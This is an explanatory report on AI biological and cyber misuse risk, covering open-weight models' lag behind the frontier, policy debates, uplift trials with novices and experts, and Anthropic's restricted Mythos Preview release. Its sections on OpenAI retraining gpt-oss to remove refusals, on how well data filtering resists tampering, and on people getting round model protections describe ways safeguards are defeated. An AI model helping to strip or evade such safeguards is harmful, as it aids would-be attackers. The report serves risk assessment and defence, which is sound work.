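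A week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Steven Adler, who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, argued in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (2025) that one company's new model is a sign that similar ones are close behind. About four months after OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that roughly matched it and that anyone could download. Adler accepted that Anthropic might be wrong about the biological danger of Opus 4, or that laboratory materials might hold attackers back more than expected, but he did not think anyone should count on either.

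### How far behind the open models are

Testers measure the lag by finding the closed model whose scores an open-weight model matches, then counting the months between the two releases. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the renamed U.S. AI Safety Institute, used this method on an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported on an earlier CAISI assessment. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

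| Source | Open-weight models | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January 2026 | General | 4 on average |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
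| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

Some of the variation in estimates of the lag comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post comparing results from 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, so the longer figure is probably closer to the truth. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test.

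The lag of open-weight models shows no clear trend. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, while UK AISI's estimate for cyber capabilities fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months.

These figures also describe models that open developers have already matched. UK AISI warned that they do not predict how long open developers will take to match two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were much better at hacking than their predecessors. As an early indication, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack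 in one of its ten attempts, so a model well behind the frontier can still be dangerous.

There is much less evidence for biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks.

Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier can also overstate how much time there is, because the first model to need safeguards may not be the most capable one overall. Claude Opus 4 scored 143 on Epoch AI's index, and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 scored 146 two months later. The margins of error overlap, and the index does not measure biology in particular, but it is not safe to assume that Anthropic's precautions delayed the spread of Opus 4's capabilities by even four months.

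### Restricting access or preparing for the spread

One response is to keep dangerous models away from terrorists for as long as possible. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare this to nuclear nonproliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that states can deter one another, but terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to limit what terrorists can do.

The proposal mainly targets computing power. Governments would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, with licences recording who holds each chip and inspectors checking that it is still there. The chips could report their location and shut down if someone moved them to a country where they weren't permitted. AI companies would also have to block misuse and guard their model weights against terrorists and disloyal employees.

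Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about a company publishing the weights of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction than about a rival superpower stealing them. The superpower would probably not use the model for bioterrorism, but publication would give it to people who might, and nobody could take it back. Hendrycks and colleagues do not ask companies to secure their models against the most capable states, because they think this could take years and would drive away foreign researchers.

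Toner accepts that AI could soon help people carry out catastrophic attacks, that some will try, and that society is not ready to stop them. But she thinks lasting nonproliferation would fail and would threaten people's freedom. Her argument depends on the difference between restricting the frontier and restricting a fixed level of ability. Only a few companies can afford to train the best model in the world, so governments can keep track of them. But every year more people can afford to train a model that reaches a fixed level, such as the ability to help a novice make a known virus.

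Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year. At first, inspectors would only have to watch large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI chips would become similarly invasive, and they could not stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

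Hendrycks and colleagues make a convincing case that chips matter, pointing out that computing power has a correlation of over 95% with test scores. This helps explain who can build the best model, but the cost of matching last year's best model still falls.

The argument is weaker when applied to model weights. Terrorists are far more likely to download a model than to train one, so their access depends mostly on when a developer publishes one. Persuading developers to wait would therefore help, and Toner supports such delays. She suspects that many people who call for nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own view.

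Adler pointed out that it is difficult to get every capable developer to wait, including those outside American jurisdiction. Dario Amodei wrote in 2026 that open models "potentially present a higher risk", according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), but suggested safety tests for all powerful models, open or closed.

Toner proposes building defences during the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its becoming widely available. Better forecasts would give defenders more time. If testers predicted a capability six months before it appeared in a frontier model, and open-weight models matched it six months afterwards, defenders would have a year to prepare. By early 2025, OpenAI was warning that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. Toner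 took this to mean that the buffer for that capability had begun.

Toner acknowledges that the plan's main weakness is that the buffer may be too short. Several threats could arrive at once, or someone could find a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. Later estimates make this worry look justified. Four to eight months is enough time for a government to warn hospitals and power companies, but not to develop a universal flu vaccine.

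### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues had made a similar case in 2024 and sorted the possible safeguards by the stage at which they act. They trace a harm from the development of an AI capability, through its spread and misuse, to the first damage and the wider consequences. Most AI safety work tries to change what developers build or who gets it. Adaptation takes the spread of the capability as given and makes misuse harder to attempt (avoidance), makes an attempt less likely to succeed (defence), or limits the consequences of a successful attempt (remedy).

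The running example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick staff into giving away passwords. A company can avoid some attempts by keeping staff contact details private. It can defend itself by training staff to recognise the emails and letting very few people see sensitive files. It can also limit the damage from a theft, for instance by storing misleading documents on its servers. In biology, screening orders for synthetic DNA would be avoidance, protective equipment would be defence, and producing a vaccine quickly during an outbreak would be a remedy.

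Unlike safeguards on a model, adaptation works whichever model an attacker uses, even if they use none, and it does not stop a virologist from getting help. But it requires hospitals, DNA suppliers and governments to act, and an AI company cannot make them.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Because attackers could remove the model's refusals, OpenAI tried to find out before the release how harmful it could become. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues retrained it to stop refusing and to do as well as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

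The retrained gpt-oss model almost never refused requests. In biology it scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and it fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. The extra training barely improved its hacking, and it could not complete any simulated network attack without hints. On most of the biology tests, at least one open-weight model already scored close to the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release. OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to what bad actors could do in biology but would not significantly advance the frontier.

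This is a much better test than counting refusals. But the result is reassuring only if OpenAI was right to judge o3 below its High threshold, which is doubtful, and even o3 had some of the new biology safeguards. Less than four months after o3 came out, anyone able to retrain gpt-oss could have a model with similar biology scores and no safeguards.

Wallace and colleagues also noted that their training data was fairly small and their software tools simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. They cautioned that comparisons with other open models can miss a danger that builds up over many small steps. They expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace, and that safe releases would then require new methods.

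### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

One such method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has less knowledge to uncover. OpenAI tried a mild version by roughly halving several sets of biology data for gpt-oss. This made little difference, as the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable model trained without the cut.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed far more data. The team, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, listed technical terms linked to dual-use biology. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% to 9% of the total. A gentler version used a classifier to put some harmless documents back. The team then trained small models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data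 and compared them.

The filtered models did badly on questions about dual-use biology, which served as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted tampering for up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of related text, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps.

Resisting 300 million tokens of retraining is impressive, but that is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion tokens in the original training, so a larger effort might still succeed. The models were also far smaller and weaker than frontier ones. Filtering also does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second safeguard helped with this, but nothing they tried withstood retraining and outside information together.

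Later research has been fairly encouraging. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical knowledge and also actively suppressed it during training. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their small model needed over 20 times as much retraining text as one with filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which filtering reduced the unwanted knowledge more in larger language models, although the largest of these models was small by frontier standards.

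Filtering also seems to work best on whole fields of knowledge. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it has been less durable for niche scientific topics, and nobody yet knows whether it can limit skills such as hacking, where attackers and defenders need the same knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that filtering huge datasets is expensive and error-prone.

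For biology, filtering virology out of the training data still looks like the most promising safeguard for open-weight models, since most people who download one do not need it for virology. Researchers who do could use a closed model through trusted access. But a developer has to choose the filter before it can train and test the new model, so filtering depends heavily on early warnings from older models.

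### What developers published in 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, without publishing a test comparable to OpenAI's. According to CAISI, the company reported no results on cyber capabilities or on how well its safeguards worked. Meta published a more similar test for Code World Model, but it did not include OpenAI's retraining step.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that even the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of its dangerous biology prompts, while the most cautious model overall refused almost every one. Better refusals might stop a novice who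 did not know how to remove them, but they would not stop a skilled attacker.

CAISI left GLM-5.2's own refusals in place, so its tests do not show the worst case. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 was better timed, coming out on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. But it covered only cyber capabilities, and four days is little time to act on a bad result.

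### Defences outside the model

Progress on the defences that Toner and others recommend has been uneven, at least in the United States. Many suppliers of synthetic DNA voluntarily check orders for dangerous sequences. Toner wanted to build on the screening rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and, in May, told officials to revise the rules. In September 2026, *Anthropic report*, a physician's newsletter (Gounder, 2026), still described gaps in DNA screening.

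In 2025 the US health department announced a programme to develop universal vaccines against flu and other viruses. It also cancelled nearly $500 million of projects using mRNA, the technology behind some of the fastest-developed Covid-19 vaccines. A universal vaccine would be very useful against an unfamiliar strain of flu, but cutting mRNA research makes it harder to respond quickly to a virus that nobody has prepared for.

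Disease detection and protective equipment show less sign of progress. In August 2026 RAND proposed nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, which Owens (2026) described for Axios in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*. They include limiting access to the riskiest biological data and treating public health preparedness as a deterrent, since an attack is less tempting if it is likely to fail. Steph Guerra, the lead author, said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", which suggests there is still time. But the measures were recommendations, and Owens gives no figures for how much detection capacity or equipment any government has added.

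## Controlled trials with novices and experts, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added biology safeguards in 2025 without knowing whether a model that does well on written tests can help someone with the physical work. There was very little evidence either way. Anthropic's laboratory trial in 2024 had only eight participants. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a non-profit then called Panoplia Laboratories, ran a much larger trial. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, had complained the year before that existing tests were too easy.

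### The Active Site trial

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates. About half came from biological subjects, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models included Claude Opus 4 and o3, and their safety classifiers were off.

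Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus does not cause disease, and Hong and colleagues kept the tasks separate as a further precaution. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour lesson in using chatbots. They then received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

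The main measure, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the harmless virus). Five people did so with the internet alone, and four with AI.

| | Internet alone | Internet and AI | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
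| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing the virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |

None of these differences was statistically significant.

### What the result rules out

The ratio in the table is the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's. For the core tasks that is 4/77 divided by 5/76, or 0.79, so people with AI were about a fifth less likely to finish. But only nine people succeeded across both groups. If three more people in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.38, and AI would have looked helpful.

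The interval shows which true effects are reasonably compatible with the data. Based on the internet group's success rate, a fivefold effect would have led to about 25 successes among the 77 people with AI, and getting only four by chance would be very unlikely. A 1.4-fold effect would have led to about seven, which could easily have dropped to four by chance. So the trial is good evidence that these models did not have a very large effect, but it is almost no evidence against a modest one.

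Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers also analysed all five tasks together. This analysis estimates a separate effect for each task but pulls every estimate part of the way towards the average, so the estimate for a task with few successes draws partly on data from the others. It also accounts for some people being better at laboratory work. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated ratio is 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% chance that AI helps at all. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

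This estimate is probably the best guide to the size of the effect, but it is weaker evidence than the planned test because Hong and colleagues chose the method after seeing the results. Other versions of the calculation gave similar answers. The top of the range, a 2.62-fold increase, would raise a 6.6% success rate to about 17%, which would matter a great deal if many people were trying.

### Where the novices got stuck

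AI seems to have helped people get started. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and its members succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Some of them might have finished the harder tasks with more time, but the trial can't show how many.

Assembling DNA went worst. People had to choose the right sequences and supplies, and the models often got these wrong. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but were no quicker to request the correct ones.

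This complicates the usual argument about tacit knowledge. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, yet more than half of the internet group learned to do it without a teacher. AI was least useful on a task that was difficult largely because the information had to be right. Better models could correct errors in that information, and Hong and colleagues point to newer biology-specific systems that already make fewer of them. The low success rate is therefore less reassuring about later models than it would be if novices had failed only for lack of manual skill.

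The participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment is an obvious thing to show a chatbot. But people who used AI more did not do noticeably better at growing cells, and the groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

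A real attacker would face different conditions from those in the trials. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But they also could not study at home, and presumably few of them cared about the outcome as much as someone planning an attack would.

### A smaller trial at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar, earlier trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. Ten staff members who had never worked in a biology laboratory were asked to get harmless bacteria to make a protein, a common research procedure that takes about three days. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

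On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about 26% of the time. Experts also helped anyone who was stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

The organisers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. People using an earlier version of ChatGPT, which could take in video and sound, kept getting instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Users of o1 did not have that problem, but complained that its long answers slowed them down.

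Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such trials should focus on how AI helps people and not aim for statistical significance, because participants vary too much. Trials should record how AI helps, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs some idea of the size of the effect, which a trial of ten people cannot provide. Active Site's trial shows that a larger group can at least rule out the most alarming possibilities.

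### Novices at a computer

The results look very different for tasks that require no lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers gave 57 novices hard biology questions and coding problems from eight sets of tests. The researchers were mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models. Some novices had only the internet, while others also had several leading models from mid-2025. They could spend up to 13 hours on the longest tasks.

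The researchers reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers. The share rose about three and a half times, from around 5% to just over 17%. That is still a far larger gain than Active Site's combined estimate of 1.42 times for a typical laboratory task.

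Novices scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test with AI and 5% without it, while virologists had averaged 22%. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores.

Novices using AI still often did worse than the AI alone. On a test of molecular biology, novices with AI scored 25%, while models alone scored 49%. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models disagreed. Novices who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one will sometimes reject the good one. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, where novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. A few participants had found some of those questions online, which may account for part of the difference.

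Together, the laboratory and computer studies suggest that some of a model's ability is lost at each stage between its answer and the finished work. This loss may shrink if people get better at using AI or if software takes over more of the steps.

In the computer study, nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble getting past safeguards. The researchers took this to mean that safeguards hardly reduced misuse in realistic conditions. That seems too strong, because the participants were answering test questions, and a model might reasonably answer many of those while refusing to help someone make a weapon.

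### What forecasters expected

Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect forecasts of its trial before it had the results. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI. In the trial, 6.6% completed them with the internet alone and 5.2% with AI.

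Superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 8% without AI and 16% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, but their forecasts imply the smallest benefit from AI. That increase of about a third is very close to Hong and colleagues' combined estimate for the core tasks. The virologists seem to have overrated the novices more than the chatbots, though with only 17 of them, the close match could easily be luck.

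Parry and colleagues had also asked respondents for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later they told respondents the trial's results and asked again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

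The forecasters changed their estimate only slightly, though the result surprised most of them. That seems reasonable, because the trial was a single test of one obstacle and used models that were about to become obsolete. The forecasters also treated laboratory skill as only part of the danger when they considered a stronger result. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate rose to 0.7%, which means they thought a fivefold gain in success would roughly double the risk.

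They did not expect such a gain soon. After learning the results, they predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low. Parry and colleagues noted that models' benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected.

### Results that arrive late

Active Site's trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. By then Claude Opus 4, which participants could use from the first day, was nearly nine months old, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. METR counted four new frontier models released during the trial. A developer usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so it cannot wait for a trial like this one.

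Trials like this are limited more by a shortage of people who can organise them than by money. Designing the tasks, getting ethical approval, recruiting participants and running the sessions took four people's full attention for more than a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions.

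METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and using benchmarks to judge models released in between. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can tighten the safeguards. If a model came out just after a trial began, the next trial would start six months later and take another two months to finish, plus time for analysis. METR thinks a few months of extra risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely.

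That works only if the developer can still change the product, as METR acknowledges. Developers can't tighten the safeguards on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Open-weight models have recently been about four to eight months behind the frontier, so they had probably caught up with the models in Hong and colleagues' trial by the time the results were published. For open-weight models, the useful trial is one run on an earlier closed model of similar ability.

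METR argues that companies should build and test safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. It adds that using safeguards early lets developers reduce the number of harmless questions their filters block. Anthropic gave a similar reason for switching on its ASL-3 protections early.

### Predicting uplift from cheaper tests

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose getting an answer sooner by using past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then estimating a new model's uplift from its scores alone. Developers would run human trials only for spot checks and for models whose estimated uplift passed a preset level.

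The simplest version fits a straight line to benchmark scores and uplift. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model scoring 40% on a biology benchmark gave people an uplift of 1.5 times, and one scoring 60% gave an uplift of 2 times. Each extra 20 points adds 0.5 to the uplift, so a model scoring 80% should give an uplift of about 2.5 times. In practice, the calculation would use several benchmarks, each with its own weight.

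One weakness of this method is that scores can't exceed 100%, so the line in this example can never predict an uplift above 3, however capable models become. Models already score close to full marks on many biology benchmarks, so the calculation would stop being useful as a warning just when developers needed one. New benchmarks could help, but researchers would have to run new human trials to connect them to uplift.

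There are also very few trials to learn from. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of people attempting harmful tasks with AI, and four of these give no figure for uplift. The rest mostly measure the quality of written answers. A formula based on them might predict how well people write plans, but Active Site's results suggest it could badly overstate what those people can do in a laboratory. For now the proposal looks most useful for deciding which model to put in the next trial, and it does not yet justify skipping one.

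Their advice on statistics is easier to adopt. They want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, and they want researchers who claim that a model is safe to show that any effect is smaller than that. Failing to find a significant difference would not be enough, though some reports on OpenAI's and RAND's 2024 studies arguably presented it as enough.

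### A study of all four kinds of weapon

Most of these trials concern biology, but *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, collected written attack plans from 527 non-experts, some of whom had used a frontier model that had not yet been released. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

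Some participants wrote a plan with the model from the start, some wrote one without it, and others wrote one alone on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. This design let Gupta and colleagues separate help with creating a plan from help with improving one. They counted uplift as "material" only if the gain on some measure was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

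By that standard, the model gave material uplift only for radiological weapons. Uplift was smallest in biology. In every field, the specialists rated at least some of the model's instructions as equal to an expert's, from 19% of plans in biology to 69% in chemistry. As in the computer study, people who received expert-level answers did not always produce much better results.

Amazon trained the model further on the problem areas, updated its filters and repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is a good example of the strategy because the safeguards were in place before a broad release. But the repeat test only measured what people could get from the model after the changes. The underlying ability may remain, and someone who got round the new protections might still find it.

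The standard for material uplift is rather strict. A model that greatly improved existing plans but did nothing for new ones would not meet it, even though an attacker who already had a rough plan could use that model. Gupta and colleagues also applied the Bonferroni correction, which Gary Marcus had criticised in OpenAI's 2024 study and which Vaccaro and colleagues warn can hide real risks. The finding of no material uplift in three fields is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, while the radiological result is more convincing because it met such a strict test. That result is also a problem for companies that concentrate on biology, since OpenAI's main categories no longer include radiological or nuclear weapons.

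### Whether experts are the people to watch

Nearly all of these participants were novices, who may not be the right people to study. A trained biologist can ask precise questions, notice wrong answers and act on good ones, and so might need only a little help to become dangerous. If so, a trial in which novices fail is weak evidence of what the people most likely to succeed could do.

Anthropic ran a written trial for Claude Mythos Preview, its April 2026 model. Biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for making a difficult virus already described in published research. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make it fail.

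| | Participants or runs | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview also did significantly better than six who had only the internet. Anthropic had said it would consider an average below 1.8 errors notable. Nobody produced a complete procedure, and the best attempt with Mythos Preview had two critical errors. Even with a perfect procedure, participants would still have had all the laboratory work to do.

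Opus 4.6 appears to have helped less than the older Opus 4.5, probably because the groups were small and the conditions differed slightly. The exact numbers are therefore weak evidence, but the drop in errors with Mythos Preview is worth taking seriously, even though every procedure would have failed.

The last row of the table is evidence against the claim that experts get more out of a model. The biologists using Mythos Preview did about as well as the model did alone, so their training seems to have added little. However, they were not specialists in this kind of work, and the model had extra tools when it worked alone.

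Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to explore what the model could do for an attacker. They typically rated it 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it gave specific, usable information and saved an expert meaningful time, and none rated it 4. The specialists liked that it could compress weeks of reading into a single session, but complained that it tended to suggest complicated methods over simple ones and rarely challenged bad ideas. A novice would be more likely than an expert to miss those mistakes and follow them. In a separate trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophe, and graders found no plan that both drew heavily on the model and was likely to succeed.

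The reason to track how much AI helps novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose there are 30,000 experts, and AI raises the chance that an expert's attempt succeeds from 10% to 15%. Suppose three million other people have some scientific training, and AI raises their chance from 0.1% to 0.2%. If the same small share of each group tried to cause harm, AI would add twice as many successful attacks by novices as by experts, even though it helps each novice far less. If AI raised the experts' chance to 25% instead, it would add more successful attacks by experts. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The share of people who want to attack may also differ between the groups.

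The objection reveals a problem with relying on novices for an early warning, though it doesn't justify ignoring them. If AI helps trained people first, a trial on novices may detect the danger only some time after it arises. Experts are also harder to guard against, because their questions look like ordinary research.

Trials with experts are harder to run. METR says that experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and the research needs closer supervision. It wants researchers to start piloting such trials now. The need has grown since Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged that its later model Mythos 5 was still below the threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than before. It also said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For the next version, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination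 in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urged Anthropic to run more evaluations with human participants and to develop new tests of whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work.

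## Cyber capabilities and the release of Mythos and Fable, 2026

By the spring of 2026, testers still disagreed about how much AI could help someone make a biological weapon, but there was much less doubt about its cyber capabilities. Anthropic had a model that could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. It gave selected defenders access to that model nine weeks before releasing one of similar ability to the public.

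Earlier tests had shown Claude's cyber capabilities growing. By March 2025 Claude could solve nearly all of a set of high-school hacking exercises, and by early 2026 it was finding flaws in real products. Mozilla used Claude Opus 4.6 to check one version of its Firefox browser and found up to 27 flaws.

Results like Mozilla's are easier to interpret than a biology score, which comes from a proxy task. Finding a security flaw in Firefox is a real-world task, and Mozilla's engineers can check that the flaw exists.

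### The limited release of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) and writing exploits (code that uses them). It had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without catching the flaw.

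Anthropic attributed these abilities to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning. If that is right, any developer will find these abilities hard to avoid, because customers want models that write good software.

Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

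The choice of partners made sense, because a repair to Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs it. But it left out most of the organisations that attackers target. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced tools.

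### What the partners found and what stayed unpatched

An update from Anthropic, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by 22 May. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 400 of these, along with 1,600 less serious bugs. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a newer version of Firefox, over ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

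It published more detail on a separate project, in which it used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source programs. Volunteers maintain many of these programs, and companies around the world build on them.

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and this severe | 1,094 |
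| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but it often overstated its severity. In the checked group, 62.4% of the flaws were real and this severe. Anthropic calculated that the same rate across all 6,202 would give a total of nearly 3,900, assuming the flaws people checked first were typical. The 530 reports also include some that Anthropic sent unchecked because maintainers had asked for them immediately.

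Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, relayed Anthropic's count of 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws of all severities, or about 6%.

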